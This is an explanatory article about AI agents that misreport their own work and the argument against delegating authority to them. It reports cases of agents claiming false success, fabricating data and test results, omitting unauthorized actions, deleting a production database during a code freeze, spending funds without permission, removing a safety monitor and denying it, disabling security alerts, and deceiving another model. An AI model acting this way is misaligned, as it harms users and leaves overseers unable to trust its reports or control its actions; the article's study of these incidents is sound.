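# Agents that misreport their own actions: the objection to delegating work to AI

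## What is the objection, and who makes it?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and code, chooses each step, and tools such as a file editor, command line or web browser carry it out. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions, an agent can change files, send emails and run other programs. Agents sometimes report that they have finished a task when they have not, and their users may find out late or never. Some critics conclude that nobody should give agents authority to act, even if they make fewer mistakes each year, because users cannot tell which reports to believe.

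### Agents, permissions, reports and logs

If an online shop charges some customers twice, its programmer might ask an agent to fix the bug. The agent needs permission at least to read and edit the shop's code and run commands that test it. The programmer may also let it release the new version to customers. Some people grant agents much more access. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, unrestricted use of a command line and the right to rewrite their own operating instructions, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks.

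Delegation means giving an agent a task and the permissions to carry it out, without watching each step. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. They stress that users hand over discretion along with authority. An instruction like "fix the double charge" leaves the agent to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide how to describe the result.

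When the agent stops, there are two accounts of its work. The log is the recorded sequence of its tool calls and their results. It might show that the agent opened a file, changed some lines and ran the tests, and that two tests failed. The report is what the agent tells the user, usually in its final message, for example that it has fixed the double charge and that all tests pass. The two can disagree because the software around the language model records the log, while the model writes the report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action. The report then becomes the main account of what changed, both for the developer and for any agent that picks up the work later.

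A misreport is a report that the log or the state of the system contradicts, or that leaves out a failure the user needed to know about. If an agent writes that the tests pass when it never ran them, that is an overclaim. If it switches off a failing test and accurately lists its other changes but doesn't mention that one, that is an omission. Neither term implies an intent to deceive. The computer scientist James Hendler, in *Would AI Lie to You?* in Communications of the ACM, argues that lying requires an intention and that AI systems have none. The objection can leave that question open, because a shop whose customers are still charged twice is harmed whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

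Real misreports are often subtler than an invented test run. In one conversation from Yang and colleagues' data, a user complained of database errors about missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user challenged it, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim that the change worked was false.

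### The argument as premises

Put as numbered steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Delegation saves effort only if the user can act on the agent's report.
2. Agents report success in many cases where they have failed.
3. A report of success therefore does not show the user which work to check.
4. A lower error rate (the share of tasks that the agent fails or leaves incomplete) makes failures rarer, but still gives no sign of where they are.
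5. Authority to act should therefore wait until users can rely on agents' reports.

Many people who deal with agents support the claim about effort. Najwa Aaraj, of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, wrote in Fortune (2026) that no company can have a person check every action and keep the productivity that justified the agent. One Reddit user, whose post Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. Even a misreport that the user catches takes effort to sort out. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

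As worded, though, the premise is too strong, because checking work often takes far less time than doing it. The shop's programmer can run the tests in a minute to check a fix that might have taken an afternoon by hand. Delegating that fix is worthwhile even if the agent's report is worthless. Delegation stops being worthwhile when checking takes about as much work as the task itself, as when someone asks an agent to read a long set of contracts and list the risky clauses. Much of the dispute arises because people have different kinds of task in mind.

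Hardly anyone disputes that agents report success after failing. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In about four out of five runs where an agent skipped some of the files, it did not tell the user. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. The rest of the argument is about these hidden failures, which are failed or incomplete tasks that the agent reports as successes.

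If an agent sends the same message after a success and after a failure, the message doesn't show which one occurred. An agent could avoid this problem by flagging the work it is unsure of, but current agents are bad at that. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues discuss this weakness in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute NIST. They report that most agents cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete correctly from the ones they will fail, and point out that an agent that cannot tell when it is likely to fail cannot pass the decision to a person at the right moment.

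Users may not fill the gap either. The 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues studied rated the most severe kinds of failure as also the hardest to notice. (These are ratings of described scenarios, so they show what people expect to notice, which could differ from what they would catch.)

The objection depends most on the step about lower error rates, which some made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks in 100 and admits 4 of the failures. Its user receives 96 reports of success, of which 16 are false. A better agent fails 5 tasks and admits 1, so its user receives 99 reports of success, of which 4 are false. Nothing in the messages indicates which 4, so the user must check more reports than before to find them all. The premise is right to that extent. But the chance that any given report of success is false has dropped from one in six to about one in 25, and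 if a failure does little harm, that is a good reason to stop checking. The premise doesn't address how much the user loses by not checking.

The Princeton submission makes a related comparison. Two models can have identical accuracy even though one fails on a fixed, recognisable subset of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A user can work around the first model's failures by keeping those tasks for people, but has no comparable workaround for the second model's.

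### Who argues it, and how strictly

The objection's conclusion about authority has three versions. In the strictest, agents have no authority to act. In a weaker one, they can have authority over work whose results somebody can check. In another, they may act unsupervised once their reports reach a stated level of honesty.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, is the clearest advocate of refusing outright to delegate work to agents. Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, wrote that agents "shouldn't be trusted with your calendar let alone your credit cards". A few weeks earlier, in *LLMs*, he had called the use of language models as agents "an accident waiting to happen" unless the field improved radically. His reasons only partly match the argument above. He objects mainly that errors add up over many steps and that the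 models have no concept of what it means to delete a database. On false reports, he agrees with Hendler that language models confabulate constantly but do not really lie, because they have no intentions. His refusal applies only to the language-model agents of summer 2025. He expects that agents built on something other than language models alone will eventually be among the biggest time-savers people have ever had.

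Marcus also reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, had suggested banning general-purpose AI agents. That would be the strictest version of the objection, though the report is second-hand. Bengio's own remarks on misreporting, which he made to Fortune in July 2026, are narrower. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), he explains that a model told not to fabricate research results may do it anyway if that is easier, "then simply lie or cover up its actions". He said that automating a task "loses its value" if agents put pleasing the user ahead of following instructions and doing the work properly, and that the habit undermines oversight. This is close to the first three premises, but he makes no proposal in these remarks about what permissions an agent should have.

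Ryan Greenblatt has given the most detailed statement of the objection by a safety researcher. He works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and set out his view in its April 2026 piece *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He almost never sees one volunteer that it may have done a poor job. He writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest". He adds that traits that go together in people need not go together in AI systems, so he uses the comparison to convey how serious the behaviour is, not to diagnose a character.

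Greenblatt expects that people will at some point have to hand nearly all research on AI safety to AI systems, and quickly. That work is open-ended and hard to check, which is where he finds misreporting worst, so he thinks the handover is more likely to go badly if agents keep misreporting. He still delegates in the meantime, running agents for long stretches on very difficult tasks, with checklists and a second agent as reviewer. He warns that this unusual way of working probably makes the problem more visible to him than to most users. He also found that if he asks an agent directly whether it completed the full instructions, it typically admits at once that it did not. This suggests that agents could sometimes report more accurately than they do, and that one direct question recovers part of what they left out.

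Practitioners tend to hold a version of the objection that limits agents to work somebody can check. In *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, Hinshelwood (2026) describes an agent that reported every task complete when half the tests were missing. He blames the setup, in which only the agent that did the work was asked whether it was done. He would let the agent do the work but not certify it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, bases a similar rule on professional duty. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), he asks developers to make the agent demonstrate that its change works and then test it by hand themselves, because a computer can never be held accountable. Aaraj recommends that companies give agents autonomy within limits that are "clear, enforceable and provable".

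This version puts a burden on whoever checks the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study from Data & Society, a research institute that examines the social effects of technology, objects to that burden. It argues that current practice often treats users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents effectively. How well a rule that somebody must check the work functions depends on the checker's time, knowledge and access to the log.

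Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to naming a reliability threshold. In *New Paper*, a 2026 post about their tests of 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. For automation, they want deployers to consider setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment, much as aviation requires certification. They expect that high-stakes unsupervised work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failure stops mattering. Their submission to NIST gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

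Those percentages measure how often an agent succeeds, and the post sets no level for how often it must admit a failure. The closest thing the researchers measure is predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and they found it the weakest dimension across the board. Their threshold is related to the honesty threshold but would not replace it, because an agent could meet a demanding standard for accuracy and still describe each of its rare failures as a success.

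Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, makes a different complaint. Berkman Klein Center's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) summarises an article in which he and Barath Raghavan argue that agents need integrity, which in security means roughly that data and the processes that handle it stay accurate and uncorrupted. In Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), he wants users to own the authoritative record of their data, so that an assistant "can't easily gaslight" them. That record would be something like a trustworthy log, though he is writing about personal data, not reports of finished work. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) adds that liability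 is one of the main ways the public can demand accuracy. A deployer who must pay for the damage an agent causes has reason to find out which of its reports are false, but may still decide to give it authority.

### Two camps with one complaint

Two groups of critics object to handing work to agents that misdescribe it, but their concerns differ. Marcus, Kapoor and Narayanan think the industry has promised more than agents can reliably do. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the gap between benchmark scores and reliability as one reason agents' economic effects have been gradual. Bengio and Greenblatt fear systems that are too capable.

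Marcus and Greenblatt differ on what happens as agents improve. Marcus sees an untrustworthy agent as a bad product, and his remedy is a better kind of system. Greenblatt worries more about an agent that gets better but still misreports its work. He thinks that, at least where work is hard to check, AI systems are learning to make their output look good faster than they are learning to make it good. He also thinks a stronger drive to appear successful could eventually lead AI systems to seize control. A fall in visible errors reassures him little, because it may come partly from better concealment.

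The two worries can also reinforce each other. In Common Dreams' *'Caught Red-Handed'* (2026), an article on nearly 700 incidents that users reported on X, an expert says that exaggerated marketing leads more people to use the technology for riskier purposes.

Each camp has also softened the objection in print. On the sceptical side, Rabanser and colleagues grant that if an agent were right 99% of the time, people might tolerate completely unpredictable failures in the remaining 1%. They disagree for high-stakes work, but by giving a figure of up to 99.999% they concede that at some error rate, not knowing where the failures are stops mattering. The fourth premise can therefore be true without the conclusion following from it, because below that rate a user could reasonably give an agent authority without being able to tell which of its reports are false.

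Greenblatt mostly uses Anthropic's models and has not seen them lie directly and with obvious intent. He thinks there is a good chance that the behaviour he describes will decrease greatly within a year. His colleague Alex Mallen, commenting on studies in which agents lied or faked results, told Reuters that such examples are not very dangerous today, according to Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits*. Mallen expects such behaviour to become harder to deal with as agents grow more capable, so his reply is about timing and does not refute the objection.

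A more direct rejection comes from people who build with agents. Laurynas Adomaitis, in an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes a system that got stuck in loops when every step needed full validation and made progress only once the agents were allowed to be imperfect. He advises committing code that is 95% correct and letting the agent fix the rest later. He argues that human teams already work this way, delegating tasks and correcting errors as they discover them. This is a good reply for errors that are easy to notice, such as a page that fails to load. It is weaker for the double charge, which might go unnoticed until a customer reads a bank statement, and an agent's confident report that the bug is gone makes an earlier discovery less likely.

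Willison has moved in the same direction since 2025, with misgivings. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He compares this to relying on another team in a large company, whose code he would not read unless something broke. The comparison bothers him because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also sees a risk of what safety engineers call the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong. He writes that each time unreviewed code turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

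## What happened in the cases cited in public?

A well-known incident had already illustrated Willison's worry about trusting an agent at the wrong moment. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and wrongly told him that he could not get it back.

### The deleted database at Replit

Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, set out to build a commercial app by "vibe coding", or describing in ordinary language what a program should do and having an AI system write the code. He used Replit's agent. Replit's website described its product as the safest place for vibe coding. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he spent about 100 hours on the project and posted daily updates on X.

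On 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and, worst of all, had lied about a unit test. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one piece of code works as intended, so an agent that misreports the result may leave its user believing that broken code works. Lemkin's post is the main evidence for these events, but it is a short summary from a frustrating day and doesn't establish how many records the agent invented, what the test showed or how he found out.

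The deletion came to light within the next three days. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the app's production database, the live copy that holds the real data. AI Incident Database's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Cyber Express, reports that the database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Fortune reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and said it had done so because it panicked when some queries came back empty.

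The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and acknowledged the complaints about the code freeze. In the statements quoted by the press, he didn't mention fake data or unit tests, so the public has only Lemkin's account of those. TechTarget cautiously described the chat images as "what appeared to be screenshots".

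Much of the coverage quotes the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had failed catastrophically and had "destroyed months of work in seconds". The confession is itself a report by the agent, and the language model produces it the same way it produces a claim that all tests pass, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. After an angry question, an apology that gives a motive fits very well. The log could show which commands the agent ran and in what order, but not whether it panicked. The phrase "months of work" is also doubtful. Since 13 July was the fourth day of the experiment, the app was little more than a week old when the database disappeared, so the phrase could be true only if Lemkin had gathered the data beforehand.

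Lemkin came to distrust the agent's admissions as well as its claims of success. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that it was wrong. Masad had confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin probably meant that the loss wasn't final.

Some retellings have also changed the details. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion and refers to permanent data loss. But Lemkin complained about the fake data before he posted about the deletion, and his complaint was about bugs. He also got the data back. The Cyber Express's headline refers to a deleted codebase, but the article describes a database.

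Masad quickly announced that Replit would automatically keep the production database separate from the development database, the copy the agent works on. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. He said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which might explain its wrong answer about rollback, and that a fix was on its way. A company spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers had previously had to separate the databases by hand, and that the agent now "cannot modify production data under any circumstance".

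That separation would have protected Lemkin's records no matter how inaccurate the agent's messages were. It does not stop an agent from inventing data in the development copy or giving a false account of a unit test. The spokesperson promised much less about inaccurate output, calling it "an ongoing battle" that involves improving the model's instructions and giving it reliable context.

Most of the people who commented did not reject agents outright. Lemkin asked how anyone could use the product in production if it ignored orders and deleted databases. But he told Fortune that such tools would eventually be ready, and he advised users to accept a new role as quality-assurance engineers. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that companies should never rely on AI guardrails alone and should apply the controls that professional developers already use. Kyler Middleton,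 a software engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, was harsher, saying that generative AI could be correct in short, well-defined ways but wasn't up to real enterprise work.

Kriti Goyal, a machine learning engineer, came closest to making this objection. She pointed out that besides making a technical error, the agent had not been truthful in its responses, and that traditional software testing isn't designed to catch this.

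### A deletion that did not happen

Outsiders cannot inspect Lemkin's log. *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week experiment in February 2026, provides much better evidence because Shapira and colleagues ran the machines themselves and released raw conversation logs alongside their case studies.

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner and its own isolated virtual machine, and talked to people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. The team encouraged the participants to try to break the agents, including those that belonged to others.

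One of the eleven case studies shows in detail how a false report of completion can arise. A researcher, Natalie, asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this twice, and Ash announced that the reset was complete.

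Ash had in fact wiped the email set-up on its own machine. The messages were stored on the servers of Proton, the email provider, and when Chris opened the mailbox on Proton's website, the email was still there. Ash had also cut itself off from its email, so Chris had to reinstall the software by hand. Chris could tell the claim was false just by opening the mailbox, but Natalie didn't own the agent and presumably had only its message to go on, which would have read the same if the email had been deleted.

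The false claim then spread. The next day Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the slogan "Nuclear options work". A day later, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". That agent had no connection with the task and was accusing Ash of a deletion that had never happened.

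Other misleading reports in the study were less clear-cut. A researcher trying to trap Ash in an endless loop asked it to keep a timestamp in a file and watch the file for changes. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point, declared "Setup Complete!" and moved on. Ash had done the setup, but the small request had put a permanent load on its owner's server. Another agent, Jarvis, listed six emails when asked for all those from a 12-hour window. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it listed all 18.

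In another case, Ash assured a researcher, who was upset that it had published their name, that "the record is gone". Ash had removed the name from its memory files, but the name was still in its current conversation. A second researcher noticed the inconsistency when Ash acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the first. Ash then explained the difference between stored memory and the current conversation. Shapira and colleagues judge that explanation accurate, though it looked evasive, and the earlier assurance misleading. Whatever the cause of the assurance, a user who wanted the name gone would have wrongly concluded that Ash no longer had it.

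These transcripts also show why an agent's confession is weak evidence. To get other people's emails, one researcher accused Ash of breaching privacy after a technical fault had lost a message. Ash accepted the accusation, apologised for the mistake and soon afterwards handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. An agent that accepts such an accusation may also admit to more than it did, or supply a motive it never had, when a furious user demands to know why it lied.

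Shapira and colleagues do not estimate how often any of this happens. They borrow their method from security testing, where a single counterexample is enough to prove a weakness. They also departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people from talking to an agent directly, and they describe the system as early in its development.

The paper's conclusion about delegation relies on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. It places its agents at level 2, where an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task, though some of them had administrator rights. A level 3 agent would also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

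### Nearly 700 complaints from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for misbehaviour in ordinary use by collecting posts on X in which people described AI systems that had deceived or disobeyed somebody. Common Dreams reports that the researchers identified nearly 700 incidents from thousands of posts between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the number of incidents rose almost fivefold over that period.

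Lav Crnobrnja posted one of the complaints in February 2026. An agent called CofounderGPT had repeatedly told him that it had fixed a bug in a dashboard, a page that displays a company's figures. It hadn't, and it then invented data to make the dashboard look repaired. When he confronted it, the agent wrote that it had not thought of this as lying and had been "rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry". A log can't confirm that motive, just as it can't confirm the panic in Replit's case, but Crnobrnja could see for himself that the dashboard was wrong.

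Another user suggested edits through xAI's chatbot, Grok, to Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's company. For months, Grok told the user about review queues, ticket numbers, waits of 48 to 72 hours and teams of human reviewers. None of these existed, or at least Grok had no access to them, and it admitted this when the user confronted it. Other people reported agents that claimed to have debugged code they never fixed, or that produced statistics from data they had never analysed.

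The 700 cases include several kinds of bad behaviour, and only some of them bear on whether users can believe an agent's report. In one, Claude Code was transcribing a video for its user and got Google's Gemini to help by convincing it that the user had a hearing impairment. Claude Code deceived another AI model, and the complaint wasn't about a false account of finished work.

This collection is good evidence that the behaviour occurs outside laboratories and in products from several companies. It also includes forms that a test designer might not have thought of, such as the imaginary review queue.

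The collection is poor evidence about trends. A misreport enters it only if somebody uses an agent, the agent misreports, the user notices and posts about it on X, and the researchers find and accept the post. Suppose people gave agents twice as many tasks, and those who noticed a problem became two and a half times as likely to post about it. The count would rise fivefold even if agents misreported at the same rate. Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were scheming nearly five times as often as in October, which treats a rise in reports as a rise in the behaviour. Comparing the count with the general volume of posts about AI would correct for more posting about AI on X, but not for how many tasks people had delegated.

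The count could also understate the problem, because it leaves out every misreport that the user never discovered, and those cases are the most central to the objection. If agents got better at making failures look like successes, complaints might fall while hidden failures increased. Estimating a rate requires a known total. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

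The Centre's researchers describe most of the incidents as low-stakes, but they worry about what the same behaviour could lead to once more capable systems do more consequential tasks. They want official bodies to track it much as governments monitor disease outbreaks. Those bodies would need usage figures from the companies as well as complaints, or they would face the same problem with trends. Rick Claypool, of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called for strong regulation and also blamed the companies' exaggerated marketing.

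### What OpenAI disclosed about its own agents

An AI company has records that Lemkin's readers and the Centre's researchers lacked. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for investigating and disclosing cases where its models behave in ways that people did not intend, along with six case reports.

Several of the six incidents involve false or missing information. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, describes a model in development, GPT-5.6 Sol, that wrote hidden notes telling itself to conceal errors from users and invent missing data. Another system could not find the figures for a routine question and made them up. In an unusual case, an unreleased model solved a problem correctly with code but faked the evidence for its answer by uploading its own file to the internet,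 so that it could satisfy a request to cite a web source.

Two more disclosures followed in October. On the 15th, OpenAI reported that a research model had completed a programming task on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by spending funds from an account it had no permission to use. The model reported the task as complete without mentioning the unauthorized spending, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The incident happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September.

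The model may have left out the tokens' source because it had already judged the matter unimportant. The tokens had no real-world value, and its recorded reasoning, quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, treated them as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI took the harsher view that the model had put its own estimate of the harm in place of the owner's consent. This also affects what the model reports, because a model that decides for itself what is harmless is also deciding what its user needs to know.

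The report of 20 October describes the most direct denial in these cases. An agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code from another project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent told the programmer the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the programmer asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

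OpenAI disclosed a related incident in the same report. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the company's security team, then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. That statement seems to have been accurate, but it left out the disabled alerts, which the researcher most needed to know about.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet for these two incidents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is weighing two explanations, overzealous instruction-following and a tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the first "benign" over-persistence. That explanation fits the actions fairly well, since the Astra agent removed the monitor to match a reference version of the code, and the Sol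 agent had an earlier instruction not to send messages. It fits the denial less well, because an agent that regarded the removal as part of its job had no obvious reason to deny it. OpenAI plans tests to distinguish the two explanations.

All of these accounts come from OpenAI, which built and ran the models, holds the logs and wrote the reports. The press coverage repeats its account. The incidents very probably happened, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures of its own. But outsiders can't tell which incidents OpenAI left out, or how the ones it published compare with the models' ordinary work.

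The retellings also differ in places. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* refers to multiple agents that told researchers their guardrails were still on, while the other accounts describe a single denial.

OpenAI has conceded part of the problem in a statement, quoted by Martin, that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the laboratories "can examine for themselves". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) shortly before the framework appeared that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". He wanted lawmakers to expand existing transparency laws so that the public would hear of the next incident whichever company it came from.

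Journalists were quicker to draw a conclusion about delegation. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* cited the test-funds case as further reason not to fully trust agents to handle major tasks on their own. But its argument rests mainly on the unauthorised spending, which would have been almost as concerning if the agent had reported it honestly.

### Four kinds of misreport

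The false statements and silences in these cases fall into four kinds, and some incidents contain more than one.

| Kind | Examples | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | Ash's "deleted" email; CofounderGPT's repaired dashboard; the unit test in Lemkin's account | Ash's owner opened the mailbox; Crnobrnja found the dashboard bug still there; Lemkin's post doesn't explain |
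| Fabricated evidence | The Replit agent's fake data and reports; CofounderGPT's invented data; Grok's ticket numbers; the made-up figures in OpenAI's September reports | Grok and CofounderGPT admitted it when their users confronted them; OpenAI investigated its own case |
| Omission | The source of the test funds; the switched-off alerts; the 12 emails missing from Jarvis's list | OpenAI found the spending 91 days later; a researcher asked Jarvis to cross-check |
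| Denial when asked | The Astra agent's answer about the monitor | OpenAI established that the agent had removed it |

The wrong answer Lemkin got about rollback doesn't fit any of these rows. It was about what Replit's platform could do, so it is more like a chatbot's false statement about the world than an agent's false account of its own work.

A user can often discover a false claim of success by looking at the result, as Chris did. Fabricated evidence is harder to catch because the dashboard shows plausible figures, and the user has to trace where they came from. When an agent omits something, there may be no false statement to doubt and no result that shows the omission. The programming task on the test network really was complete, so checking whether it worked would not have shown whose funds had paid for it.

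The easiest check is to ask the agent what it did, but this fails if the agent denies it. Greenblatt found that agents typically admit unfinished work when he asks them directly, and Jarvis gave its full list when asked. The Astra agent's denial is a counterexample, and Ash's apology to a manipulative researcher suggests that a direct accusation can also lead an agent to admit something the facts don't support. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes only one message, but the answer doesn't settle what the agent did.

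The press favours denials and dramatic confessions, which may distort the picture of ordinary misreporting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described the most common failures in everyday use as simple forms of deception, such as pretending to have completed a task. If that still holds, the typical misreport is more like CofounderGPT's dashboard than the Astra agent's monitor.

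The cases also differ in how much an honest report would have helped. Lemkin's database would still have been gone, although an accurate answer about rollback would have spared him some of the alarm. An honest answer about the missing monitor would have let the programmer restore it at once. Natalie could have stopped relying on the password as soon as she learned that the email still existed. Crnobrnja's complaint was almost entirely about the reporting. If the agent had admitted that it couldn't fix the dashboard bug, it would have been an ordinary nuisance, and he could have passed the job to somebody else after the agent's first failed attempt.

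## How does misreporting differ from hallucination?

The wrong answer that Lemkin got about rollback concerned Replit's platform, so it is what researchers call a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement by a model, usually about the world or a source. People often treat agents' misreports of their own actions as hallucinations too. chatainews' *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025), a reposted news passage, goes straight from how often OpenAI's o3 model invented facts about people to an outside finding that it invented actions of its own. The two errors may well share a cause, but they affect the user differently.

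### A wrong date and a false pass

OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, the company's own test of what a model knows about people. That was about twice the rate of o1, an earlier model. If one of those answers gives the wrong birth year for a politician, the user can look the year up without needing anything from OpenAI. The mistake also doesn't make other mistakes in the answer harder to find.

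"All tests passed" is a statement about the agent's own work, so it can't be checked in a reference book. The shop's programmer can check it only against the log or by rerunning the tests. Other people, such as a manager who gets the agent's summary by email, may be able to do neither. A false pass also hides other errors, because it removes the signal that would have prompted a closer look, and the double charge goes unfixed.

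Smyth and colleagues found a version of this when they planted defects in files for agents to review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Skipping files presumably caused the misses. An agent that skipped the same files and admitted it might have missed just as many defects, but its user would have known that some files still needed reading.

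These differences have exceptions. Rerunning a test to check an agent's report can take less time than tracing an obscure date, and an invented citation also removes a check, because readers use citations to verify other claims.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not. The model could use some tools but had no laptop, yet in one example it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

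This is a borderline case. The claim is a misreport because it describes how the model got its answer. But it resembles a silly hallucination in that a user can reject it without a log, just by knowing that chatbots don't own laptops. The numbers are more dangerous than the claim about the laptop, because someone who took "I ran the code" as a reason not to recalculate them would be in the same position as the programmer with the false pass. If o3 had instead claimed to use a tool it really had, a user couldn't have told from the sentence alone that the claim was false.

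Ordinary users saw the same behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples from X in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. In one, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a coffee shop. When another user asked for the source of a statistic about scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions. That answer combines hallucination with misreporting, because it supports a doubtful claim about the world with an invented account of how o3 learned it.

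Later work has mostly moved to agents with real tools and full logs, which give much clearer evidence. Smyth and colleagues describe a study in which Guo and others made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. Anthropic now scores false completion claims in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding work.

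Anthropic also acknowledges that its Opus 5 model can pass on unverified claims from subagents, the agents it starts to do parts of a job. The main agent's statement is then about another agent's work, much like a fact taken from an unreliable source. The user still reads it as an account of the job and has the same reason to check it.

### A false witness in Philadelphia

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police department's website on 18 July 2026. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and offered to be contacted. Anthropic had set it to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data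 and making purchases, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

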